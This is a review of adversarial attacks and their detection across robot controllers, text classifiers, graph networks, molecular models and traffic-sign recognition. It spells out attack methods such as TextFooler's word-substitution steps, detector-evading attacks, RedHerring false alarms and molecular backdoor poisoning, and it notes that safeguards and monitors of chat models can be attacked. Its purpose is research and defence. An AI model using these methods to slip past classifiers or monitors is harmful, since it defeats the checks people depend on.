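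The best detector in the follow-up averaged 0.958. It combined a model that predicts the next state with one that reconstructs the previous state, but the forward model alone did about equally well, and Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps helped much more than adding the second model. For faults of medium strength, it raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but also raised the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. A score at one moment was therefore enough to reveal most of these faults, and averaging revealed some of the rest.

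Slow changes are harder to detect. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, added a steadily growing error to the velocity readings of four simulated robots and monitored the prediction error of a dynamics model. The share of runs in which the detector raised an alarm rose from almost none to almost all within a narrow range of drift rates. Hong also tested an error that rises and falls regularly. No detector found it at any strength, and Hong concluded that the prediction error contains no sign of it. Comparing the two at the same nominal strength exaggerates the difference, because a steady drift of 0.01 per step reaches 7 after 700 steps, while a cycle of strength 0.01 never exceeds 0.01. The strongest cycle tested, 0.5, was no larger than the error that a steady drift of about 0.0007 per step reaches by the end of a run.

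A robot can also fail before the detector has enough data. With a drift of 0.05 per step, Hong's one-legged robot fell after 25 steps on average, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data, so none raised an alarm. Even with almost no drift, the robot fell in about half of its runs, so the drift did not cause every fall.

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tested a real quadcopter by hitting it with a broomstick in flight. Their model predicted the next 16 steps, and its error peaked clearly at the blow. During normal flight, the error was larger and more variable than in simulation, because the simulation only approximates the real aircraft. In their other experiments, some changes looked like noise in the average error but were often still visible in individual readings.

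## Attacks on text classifiers and attempts to detect them

Unlike a failing engine, an attacker can choose the fault that is hardest to detect. If a hate-speech filter keeps blocking someone's posts, they can reword them until one gets through. Several detectors catch most of the standard attacks on text classifiers, but few have been tested against an attacker who knew about them.

### Changing words instead of pixels

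An image attack can change a pixel value by half a percent without anyone seeing the difference, but any change to text affects at least one whole character, and a single new word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) points out that language is discrete, that meaning limits which changes make sense, and that models are sensitive to how they split text into tokens.

The least visible change is to swap letters for identical-looking ones from another alphabet. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), this got 41% of texts past a detector of machine-written text, but only 2% when a filter first converted the lookalikes back to ordinary letters. Spell-checkers often catch misspellings, according to *RTD-Guard* (2026). Synonym substitutions are harder to notice. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), annotators who knew a text might have been attacked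 located altered spellings with 96% accuracy but did worse on synonyms.

Much of the research therefore concerns word substitution. A well-known attack, TextFooler, comes from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It needs access to the classifier's probabilities and has three steps, which *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) sets out:

1. Remove each word in turn. The word's importance is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct class.
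2. For each important word, list possible replacements with similar embeddings.
3. Replace words in order of importance until the prediction changes.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 95% probability of being positive. Deleting "smart" lowers the probability to 60%, and deleting "romantic" lowers it to 93%. These drops give the words importance scores of 0.35 and 0.02, so TextFooler tries to replace "smart" first.

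### Success rates and lost meaning

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) ran TextFooler and three other attacks on BERT classifiers in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. PWWS replaces words with synonyms from a lexical database, and BAE uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context. TF-adj is TextFooler with stricter limits on how much the new words and sentences may differ from the originals. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on texts that BERT had classified correctly.

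| Attack | IMDB film reviews | AG News topics | SST-2 film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99% | 81% | 96% |
| PWWS | 97% | 57% | 87% |
| BAE | 64% | 14% | 61% |
| TF-adj | 11% | 5% | 5% |

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 91.9% to 0.6%. It rarely succeeded under stricter limits on word replacements, so most of its successes depended on replacements that those limits rule out.

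Such replacements often change a sentence's meaning. In TextFooler's original evaluation, people judged whether the altered sentences were similar to the originals. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words, and proposes asking them instead whether the change preserved the meaning. Its examples include ungrammatical TextFooler outputs that also change the meaning.

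If an attack changes a text's meaning, the classifier may be right to change its answer. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, give the example of the BAE attack changing "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". They asked people to label altered reviews as positive or negative. Among the SST-2 sentences altered by BAE, people reversed the original label for 59.7% of those a detector had missed and 13.6% of those it had caught. The detector caught 45.9% of BAE's examples, so the correct label had probably changed for about 39% of all of them. The same calculation for TextFooler gives about 21%. Ordinary disagreement between readers may explain some of these reversals. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) allows for this by also having participants label unaltered texts.

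### Attacks on newer and larger classifiers

Larger models are not reliably safer from attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters by appending a short string to a text instead of changing its words. On IMDB, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Attackers can also target the safeguards and monitors of chat models, including filters such as T3 that are trained only on safe prompts.

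*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) returns to synonym substitution and assumes that the attacker sees only the predicted label, as with most commercial services. Earlier attacks of this kind fix one substitution before trying the next, so they can miss good combinations. LBA keeps sampling combinations and favours positions where a change has flipped the label before. It outperformed earlier label-only attacks on six models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o.

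*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports that a simpler search failed on 49 of 50 texts because no single word substitution lowered a RoBERTa detector's score enough to be worth making. The paper concludes that the evidence of machine writing is spread across the text. But the search tried one word at a time, so it could have missed substitutions that lower the score only in combination.

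Rewriting a text freely gives an attacker more options than replacing words with synonyms. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) lists an attack in which 90.7% of the altered texts misled HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models rewrote statements to mislead a classifier that separates truthful statements from deceptive ones. Its AUROC was 0.59 after rewriting by people and 0.77 after rewriting by language models. Despite the higher AUROC, the classifier recognised only 9% of the deceptive statements after rewriting by language models. It still ranked many of them as more suspicious than truthful ones, but nearly all fell on the truthful side of its threshold.

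### Detection by density and by word frequency

Yoo and colleagues look for altered texts in the classifier's embedding space. Like Lee and colleagues, they fit a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class. To avoid the errors that low-variance directions cause in such distances, they first compress BERT's 768-dimensional embedding to 100 dimensions with kernel PCA, a form of principal component analysis that can follow curved patterns. They then estimate each class's mean and covariance from the most compact half of its training texts, which keeps outliers from distorting the result. The score is

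$$s(x) = -\log \mathcal N(z;\, \mu_{\hat y}, \Sigma_{\hat y}),$$

where $z$ is the compressed embedding and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. A text is suspicious if its embedding would be improbable for the class that the classifier chose.

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, detect attacks by their tendency to replace common words with rarer ones. On IMDB, the words that PWWS replaced typically occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, and their replacements about 80 times. The detector swaps each rare word for a more common synonym and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its answer drops sharply.

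In one example, PWWS changed "smart" and "sweet" to "impertinent" and "odoriferous" in a sentence praising a romantic comedy. The classifier switched from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. The detector's swaps happened to restore both original words, and confidence in "negative" fell to about 0.1%, a drop that revealed the attack.

Yoo and colleagues built a benchmark of altered texts covering four attacks, four datasets and four models. They tested detectors on two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, and left out two combinations of attack, dataset and model with too few successful attacks. Their density method had the highest AUROC in 29 of the remaining 30 combinations. The table shows some of the results for BERT. "Plain Gaussian" is the method of Lee and colleagues, applied to one layer without training on adversarial examples.

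| Dataset and attack | Perplexity | Word frequency | Plain Gaussian | Density method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 0.769 | 0.871 | 0.945 | 0.977 |
| IMDB, BAE | 0.673 | 0.709 | 0.937 | 0.969 |
| IMDB, TF-adj | 0.679 | 0.784 | 0.953 | 0.987 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.798 | 0.877 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 0.734 | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.866 |
| SST-2, BAE | 0.670 | 0.603 | 0.768 | 0.810 |

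The exception is PWWS on SST-2, where word frequency scored 0.001 higher. Word frequency did much worse against BAE and TF-adj, whose tighter constraints allow fewer rare words. Density was less accurate on SST-2, perhaps because the median text there has only 16 words, compared with 161 in IMDB.

This comparison omits the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability. In tests by Yin and colleagues, that score was slightly better than the density method at detecting TextFooler attacks on all four datasets, with an AUROC of 0.880 compared with 0.865 on SST-2. Standard attacks stop as soon as the predicted label changes, so most altered texts end up near the boundary between two classes, where the classifier is unsure. The density method may largely be detecting the same uncertainty.

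### Attacks that take the detector into account

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors of adversarial images and evaded them all, which is a discouraging precedent for text. One detector was a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attack was not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended classifier directly, they succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average.

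Neither text detector has been tested this thoroughly. Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to replacement words as common as the originals. The attacks succeeded much less often because they had fewer candidates, but the researchers published no detection rates for those that still worked.

Yoo and colleagues let attacks continue until the classifier was 90% confident in the wrong answer. For TextFooler on IMDB, the density method's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.947 with BERT and from 0.986 to 0.929 with RoBERTa. The longer attacks changed more words, which made them easier to detect by word frequency. In one of the four tests, the word-frequency method then outperformed the density method.

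These AUROCs understate how much detection worsened. Yin and colleagues ran a similar test on SST-2 with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary texts. Density's AUROC against TextFooler fell only from 0.865 to 0.815, but the share of altered texts it caught fell from 62.9% to 31.9%. Word frequency's detection rate barely changed against TextFooler, from 62.9% to 61.8%, but fell from 37.6% to 20.4% against BAE. Density still did far better than random guessing here, since randomly flagging 10% of these texts would give an F1 of only 17%. Yin and colleagues describe it as worse than random guessing because its F1 was below 50%.

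Their own detector, ADDMU, combines two measurements: how much the prediction varies when random units of the network are switched off, and how unsure the classifier becomes when random words are hidden. It caught 67.1% of TextFooler's ordinary examples and 62.0% of the more confident ones. However, the longer attack targets the classifier's confidence rather than these measurements, so the test does not show how well ADDMU would detect an attack designed to evade it.

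An attacker with full access to the model could target the density score itself, which Yoo and colleagues acknowledge would easily evade their method. They approximated such an attack by continuing to alter each text until the classifier was almost certain of the wrong answer. The resulting texts had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning, so a person or a different detector might notice them.

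*DA3* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model to propose replacements that keep the classifier's confidence high and the Mahalanobis distance low. On SST-2 with RoBERTa, 94.3% of its attacks both fooled the classifier and passed a Mahalanobis check. An older attack that wasn't designed to evade detectors reached 94.8%. With its threshold set to flag only about 1% of training texts, the check missed nearly all attacks of both kinds on this model.

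Attackers can also aim for false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) adds words that trigger the detector while the classifier still gives the right answer. Moderators who see repeated alarms on correctly labelled posts may stop trusting the detector. The attack lowered the accuracy of word-frequency detection by 62 points on average, compared with 39 points for each of two other detectors, even though word-frequency detection had mostly withstood attacks that simply ran for longer. Checking the classifier's confidence as well restored detection accuracy to as much as 80%.

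The main results for newer detectors still come from fixed attacks. *RTD-Guard* uses the same four attacks as Yoo and colleagues. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) measures how far a text's embedding moves when important words are hidden, and reports more than 85% accuracy on three attacks.

### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Here a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust to changes of size $e$ on an input $x$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance $e$. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust to changes of size $e/2$. Given a possibly altered input $\hat x$, the classifier works as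 follows:

1. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, output the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within distance $e/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and output that input's label. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose that $\hat x$ is within $e/2$ of the original $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label must be correct, because $\hat x$ is also within $e$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search cannot come up empty, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

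$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac e2 + \frac e2 = e.$$

The detector is robust up to distance $e$, so its label for $x'$ must be correct too. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of size $e/2$ yields a slow detector robust to changes of size $e$.

The key step uses only the triangle inequality, so the proof also holds when distance is the number of substituted words. If $\hat x$ differs from the original in two words and $x'$ differs from $\hat x$ in two, then $x'$ differs from the original in at most four. A detector robust to four substitutions therefore gives a classifier robust to two. However, the search may be far too slow to run. With ten possible replacements per word, a computer could check the roughly 19,000 ways to change one or two words in a 20-word sentence, but there are more than $10^{25}$ ways to change ten words in a 160-word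 review.

A genuine positive review and a genuine negative one may differ only in having "bright" or "bad", so no detector can label both correctly and also be robust to every one-word change. Realistic robustness claims must therefore be limited to replacements that preserve meaning, but a distance based on such replacements can violate the triangle inequality. For example, "clever" can replace "smart", and "smart" can replace "stylish", but "clever" cannot replace "stylish". The theorem applies directly if the permitted replacements form fixed groups of interchangeable words, but not to every synonym list.

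Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims about 14 image detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The results for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, for example, implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, while the best known classifier reached 59%. Tramèr thinks these claims more likely result from weak attacks in the original tests, although a slow classifier could in principle be that much better.

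A similar calculation applies to the density method on IMDB, which missed 3.4% of TextFooler's successful examples at a false-alarm rate of 10%. BERT misclassified 8.1% of unaltered reviews, so if no attack were stronger than TextFooler, at least 78.5% of reviews would be safe (100 − 10 − 3.4 − 8.1). With suitable groups of synonyms, the theorem would then imply that the same BERT model could be turned into a slow classifier with this accuracy against half as many substitutions. TextFooler reduces BERT's own accuracy to 0.6%, so it is more plausible that stronger attacks would get past the detector.

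## Attacks on graph and molecular models

A graph neural network classifies each node partly by its neighbours, so an attacker can change a node's predicted label without altering the node itself. A fraudster who controls a few accounts could link them to a stranger's account and change how the network classifies the stranger. With molecular models, changing one atom of the input makes a different substance, for which a different prediction may be correct.

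### Adding and removing edges

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after training, while the model's parameters stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. Poisoning is a realistic threat in node classification because the labelled and unlabelled nodes usually belong to one graph, which the model processes as a whole during training. A budget limits how many edges the attacker may add or remove.

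Suppose a model averages a node's score with those of its neighbours and labels the account honest if the average is positive. A node and its two neighbours all score +1, so the average is +1. If an attacker adds four edges to nodes that score −1, the average falls to (3 − 4)/7 = −1/7 and the label changes. A node with 20 neighbours at +1 would still average 17/25 = 0.68 after the same attack. Removing edges can also change the label. A node that scores −1 but has two neighbours at +1 averages 1/3, and without those edges it averages −1. Score propagation averages detection scores in much the same way, so it has the same weakness.

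*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, the first well-known attack on such networks. Nettack trains a simplified network on the same data and calculates how much each permitted change to an edge or a node's features would favour a wrong class. It makes the most damaging change and repeats the process until it reaches the maximum number of changes. To keep the attack inconspicuous, it permits only changes that roughly preserve the distribution of edges per node and which features occur together.

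On the Cora citation network, the Nettack attack cut the share of target papers that a graph convolutional network classified correctly from 90% to 1%, even though Zügner and colleagues retrained the model on the altered graph. Adding random links to papers on other topics left 61% correct. When Nettack could alter only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, 67% stayed correct. Nettack had a generous budget of two more changes than the target had links, so it could make five changes for a paper with three links.

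Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, tested smaller budgets in more than 453,000 training runs. In the evasion tests on Cora, the seven attacks made an undefended graph convolutional network misclassify between 13% and 32% of target nodes after a single change to the graph. The nodes with the most links were much harder to attack. Earlier studies mostly chose targets by the model's confidence, which left out many of these nodes and made the networks look more fragile than they are.

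### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2017 that detectors of adversarial images fail against attacks designed to evade them, but researchers working on graphs largely ignored the lesson. They typically attacked an ordinary network, then tested whether their defence withstood the same altered graph. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences by approach and chose seven before running any experiments:

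- Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes whose features have little in common.
- SVD-GCN replaces the table of edges with an approximation that keeps only its broad patterns.
- ProGNN learns a cleaned-up graph and a classifier together.
- GRAND trains on randomly altered copies of the node features and encourages the predictions to agree.
- GNNGuard filters out edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer.
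- RGCN represents nodes by probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median.

Mujkanovic and colleagues designed a separate attack for each defence, using full knowledge of the model and its parameters. They also tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on unaltered graphs. They tested evasion and poisoning attacks against single nodes and against the whole test set, using two citation networks, Cora ML and Citeseer.

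To summarise robustness across budgets, they plotted accuracy against the number of changed edges and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the links, since beyond that point it would be better to throw the graph away. Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average, compared with attacks transferred from an ordinary network. (This is a relative fall in the area, not a loss of 40 points of accuracy.)

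Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network, and most of the others did about as well as it. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% once the attacker could change 2% of the edges. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their developers had reported.

The true robustness may be even lower, because a better attack might break the defence with fewer changes. However, real attackers seldom know a model's parameters. They might still not need much time, as a first working attack took about half an hour to develop for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

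### Why filters for unusual edges fail

Several of these defences began with an observation about one attack. Nettack, for example, tends to link nodes with dissimilar features, so a filter that removes such links stops many of its changes. An attacker who knows the filter can choose edges that pass it. If the filter deletes links between papers that share less than 5% of their words, the attack in the averaging example needs only four papers from the wrong class that share slightly more than 5% with the target. Cora ML has 2,810 papers, so the filter narrows the attacker's choice but leaves plenty of suitable edges.

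A filter also cannot restore an edge that the attacker has removed. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deleting edges worked unusually well against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, while adding links to highly connected nodes worked against SVD-GCN. A defence that withstands the altered graphs that defeat another defence may therefore still have a serious weakness of its own.

In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard was the best defence on graphs where linked nodes usually share a class. Only about 5% of target nodes were misclassified after one change in the evasion tests. But the benchmark deliberately excluded attacks designed around a defence's mechanism, so it may overstate how robust a filter like GNNGuard is. A simple attack with no optimisation was the most successful in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended networks, which suggests that the elaborate attacks were poorly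 matched to the defences. On the Chameleon network, GNNGuard got a perfect robustness score because it deleted every edge, so its predictions ignored the links and no attack on them could have an effect.

Detecting the attack is difficult for similar reasons. Statistical tests often compare a whole graph before and after an attack, as Nettack's check on the number of links does. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that such tests can miss an attack that changes only a small share of the edges. Five new edges among the 7,981 in Cora ML would barely affect any overall statistic. The paper's detector, LEO, scores individual edges instead. It found attack edges better than eleven competitors in 23 of 28 cases, and removing the edges it flagged made node classification more accurate. An attacker who knows LEO's scores could still look for harmful edges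 that it rates as ordinary. Tramèr's theorem also applies here, with changed edges in place of substituted words.

Some newer defences have been tested against attackers who know about them. *RGDM* (2026) adds synthetic graph structures to the training data and tests the result against a poisoning attack that changes 25% of the edges in the final, augmented graph. According to the paper, the added structures still improved the classifier. *GPromptShield* (2026) uses about 2,700 altered graphs from the attacks by Mujkanovic and colleagues as a minimum test, which can show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. SVD-GCN, for example, would have passed part of the test if the collection had not included the graphs made to defeat it.

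### What counts as a small change to a molecule

Adding one citation rarely changes a paper's topic, but changing one atom can change a molecule's potency a hundredfold, an effect known as an activity cliff. Robustness tests therefore have to distinguish between rewriting a molecule's description and changing the molecule itself. Rewriting the description doesn't affect the correct answer, but changing the molecule may, and only a measurement or a reliable calculation can then establish the new one.

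SMILES strings make the first kind of test easy, because the same molecule can have many valid strings. Ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC, depending on which end comes first. If a model predicts different solubilities for the two strings, we know without measuring the solubility that at least one prediction is wrong.

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning models on the same questions with molecules written as standard and randomly reordered strings. The questions included finding the shortest path between two atoms, naming a molecule and predicting the product of a reaction. The models generally did worse on the reordered strings. The paper suggests that they partly relied on patterns of characters instead of working out the whole molecular graph. Those models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

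*Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) describes canonicalisation, a simple defence against this attack. Software visits the atoms in a fixed order to produce a single string for each molecule. A model that receives only these canonical strings must give the same answer however the user wrote the molecule, although that answer can still be wrong.

Tests that alter the molecular graph are harder to interpret. Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, found that the AUROC of pretrained graph networks adapted to the BACE and Tox21 molecular datasets fell sharply when an attack changed atom features, bonds or both. They greatly reduced this drop by keeping the pretrained network fixed and training small additional inputs against simulated attacks. But the attack rules limit only the size of the change and don't require the altered graph to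 be a possible molecule or to keep the original's property, so some predictions counted as errors may be for inputs that have no correct label.

### Predictions that should have changed

A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the correct one has changed. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four models that predict a protein's structure together with the position of a bound ligand: AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

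The main example was CDK2, a protein of about 300 amino acids that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Masters and colleagues tested three altered versions of CDK2, each with different replacements for the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. The first used glycine, which removes their side chains. The second used phenylalanine, which fills the binding pocket with bulky, water-repelling groups. The third used amino acids that differ greatly from the originals in size and polarity. With glycine, all four models still placed ATP in much the same position. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still placed it entirely inside the blocked pocket, and several predicted structures contained overlapping atoms.

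In physical simulations run as an independent check, ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the original protein and 42% in the glycine version, but never in the other two. Predicting that ATP stays in place was therefore not clearly wrong in the glycine test, and the other two tests are better evidence of failure.

Masters and colleagues then applied all three changes to 285 protein-ligand complexes and predicted the resulting structures with AlphaFold3. In each test, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 42% to 52% kept the original position after the change, compared with 78% for the unaltered proteins. The share that kept the original position depended little on the confidence score, so a chemist could not use the score to pick out the impossible structures.

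The models' predictions differed when the ligand was changed. In simulation, adding two methyl groups to glucose almost stopped it from binding to its protein. AlphaFold3 moved glucose out of the pocket gradually as methyl groups were added, Chai-1 moved it out at once, and Boltz-1 still placed the fully methylated molecule near the original site. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom hardly moved the molecule.

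A likely explanation is that most of these models take related proteins and known structures as inputs, and the search for them will probably return the same ones after 11 of 300 amino acids are altered. Three of the four models behaved similarly on MEK1, a complex absent from their training data, so the failure was not limited to memorised examples. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* extends the criticism to protein structure prediction and also reports that the confidence scores fail.

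A novelty detector would also have trouble here, because the altered proteins are nearly identical to familiar ones. The few differences determine whether the ligand binds.

### Poisoned molecular data under chemical checks

Attackers can also plant a backdoor by adding mislabelled training molecules that share a particular fragment, the trigger. The trained model works normally on ordinary molecules but tends to give the attacker's chosen label to any molecule with the trigger. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, point out that earlier studies treated the trigger as an arbitrary change to a graph, so chemistry software would reject many of the resulting records before training.

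Their check, ChemGuard, accepts a record only if its string describes a valid molecule and matches the submitted graph. They tested four older attacks and a new one designed to produce valid molecules, poisoning 10% of the eligible training records. The datasets cover entry into the brain (BBBP), inhibition of an enzyme (BACE), side effects (SIDER) and toxicity (Tox21). An attack's success rate is the share of test molecules from other classes that the model gives the attacker's label once the trigger is added.

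| Dataset | Older attacks, success without checks | Older attacks, success with checks | Older attacks, records accepted | Valid attack, success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 61–73% | 46–54% | 8–13% | 69% |
| BACE | 48–83% | 13–27% | 10–17% | 99% |
| SIDER | 50–86% | 45–53% | 5–11% | 99% |
| Tox21 | 43–97% | 17–25% | 24–26% | 82% |

The checks rejected most records from the older attacks but none from the new one. Accuracy on ordinary molecules fell by about 1 to 5 percentage points, so a developer might not notice anything wrong.

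On BBBP, the checks accepted only 8% to 13% of the older attacks' poisoned training records, yet those attacks succeeded on about half of the test molecules. A test molecule that fails the checks counts as a failed attack, so the triggers must have passed far more often in testing than in training, which is odd if the same rule applied to both. The results for the new attack don't have this problem, because all its records passed.

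Detectors that examine the training data afterwards did little better. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outlying embeddings, reduced the new attack's success on SIDER only from 99.2% to 98.5%. The attack favours poisoned molecules that resemble genuine members of the target class, so their embeddings are not outliers. Against a version of the attack without this preference, the detector reduced success to 39%, so like edge filters, it worked much better when the attacker had not prepared for it. The attack also succeeded 93% of the time on SIDER against a defence with a mathematical guarantee, which is possible because such guarantees cover only changes up to a stated size.

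### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter a model's prediction. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and outputs the most common prediction. Two similar inputs produce largely the same copies, so the vote counts for each prediction cannot differ much between them.

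Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, worked out exactly how much the votes can differ for discrete data. Suppose an input consists of zeros and ones, and each entry keeps its value with probability 0.8. If a class wins a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above 0.8, then after any single change to the input it still wins at least

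$$0.2 + 4\,(p - 0.8).$$

With $p = 0.9$ this is 0.6, still a majority, so the prediction is certified against one change. By the same reasoning, the share must be above 87.5% to certify against one change, 96.9% for two and 99.7% for five. Adding more noise lowers these thresholds but makes the copies harder to classify.

The changes the method can certify against are therefore small. On black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, it certified correct answers for 92.1% of pictures against one changed pixel, 77.4% against two and 9.7% against seven. An exhaustive search showed that 92.6% withstood two changes, so the certificate can understate robustness.

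Graphs need a different kind of noise, one that adds edges much more rarely than it removes them. Cora ML has almost four million possible pairs of papers but only 7,981 real links, so randomly changing 1% of the pairs would add about 39,000 false links.

A certificate also has to define distance sensibly. Consider three nodes in a row, with links 1–2 and 2–3. Swapping the numbers of the first two nodes turns the links into 1–2 and 1–3. One edge seems to have disappeared and another to have appeared, but the graph is the same. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, therefore measure the distance after the best possible realignment:

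$$\hat d(x, x') = \min_{g} d(x,\, g \cdot x').$$

Here $g$ is any renumbering of the nodes or, for a molecule in space, any rotation. A graph neural network processes nodes the same way however they are numbered, so a certificate against three changed edges, for example, also covers those changes followed by any renumbering.

With rotation, the correct output may have to change as well. If a molecule turns by 90 degrees, its energy stays the same but the forces on its atoms turn with it. Schuchardt and colleagues call a prediction robust if, for every $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and every rotation $g$,

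$$d_{\text{out}}\bigl(f(x),\; g^{-1} \cdot f(g \cdot x')\bigr) \le \delta.$$

The inverse rotation $g^{-1}$ undoes the output's rotation before the comparison. If the model is exactly rotation-equivariant, meaning $f(g \cdot x') = g \cdot f(x')$, the rotation cancels. An ordinary certificate for atoms moved by up to $\varepsilon$ then also holds when the whole molecule rotates by any angle. Smoothing preserves equivariance if the noise distribution is the same in every direction.

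These guarantees cover whether a prediction is stable, not whether it is correct. Lee and colleagues also tested molecular fingerprints from the BACE dataset, where changing one of the 1,024 entries could push an ordinary decision tree's prediction to 0 or 1. A smoothed tree was more stable. But changing one atom usually alters several fingerprint entries, and some changes to a fingerprint correspond to no real molecule. If changing an atom destroys the molecule's activity, a certificate that the prediction stays the same guarantees a wrong prediction for one of the two molecules.

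## Attacks on object detectors and controllers

An attacker can edit a text or a molecular record directly, but to fool a car's object detector they usually have to change the scene in front of the camera, for example by sticking a printed patch on a road sign. A patch covers only a small part of the image but can change that part as much as the attacker likes. It has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change.

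### Hidden signs and false signs

Hiding attacks make a detector miss a real object, and appearing attacks make it report an object that isn't there. An OOD score could flag the box around a false sign, but hidden signs, like the objects that detectors ignore in tests, have no box to flag.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether hiding attacks work on commercial cars more generally. They reproduced three published attacks, designing the patches with two public object detectors and no access to the cars' software. They drove four recent cars from best-selling brands past the altered stop signs and speed-limit signs.

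This gave 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, each tested three times. Two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, worked every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. In the original papers, the same attacks had averaged a 51.6% success rate on unfamiliar models. The published rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, hid the stop sign from one car in every test.

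### Why memory makes hiding harder

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the way cars store signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to work only once.

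Suppose the approach to a sign contains $m$ such moments, and the attack works at each with probability $x$, independently of the others. The success rates are then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding attacks succeed 3% of the time and appearing attacks 97%, although both fool the detector in half of the individual moments.

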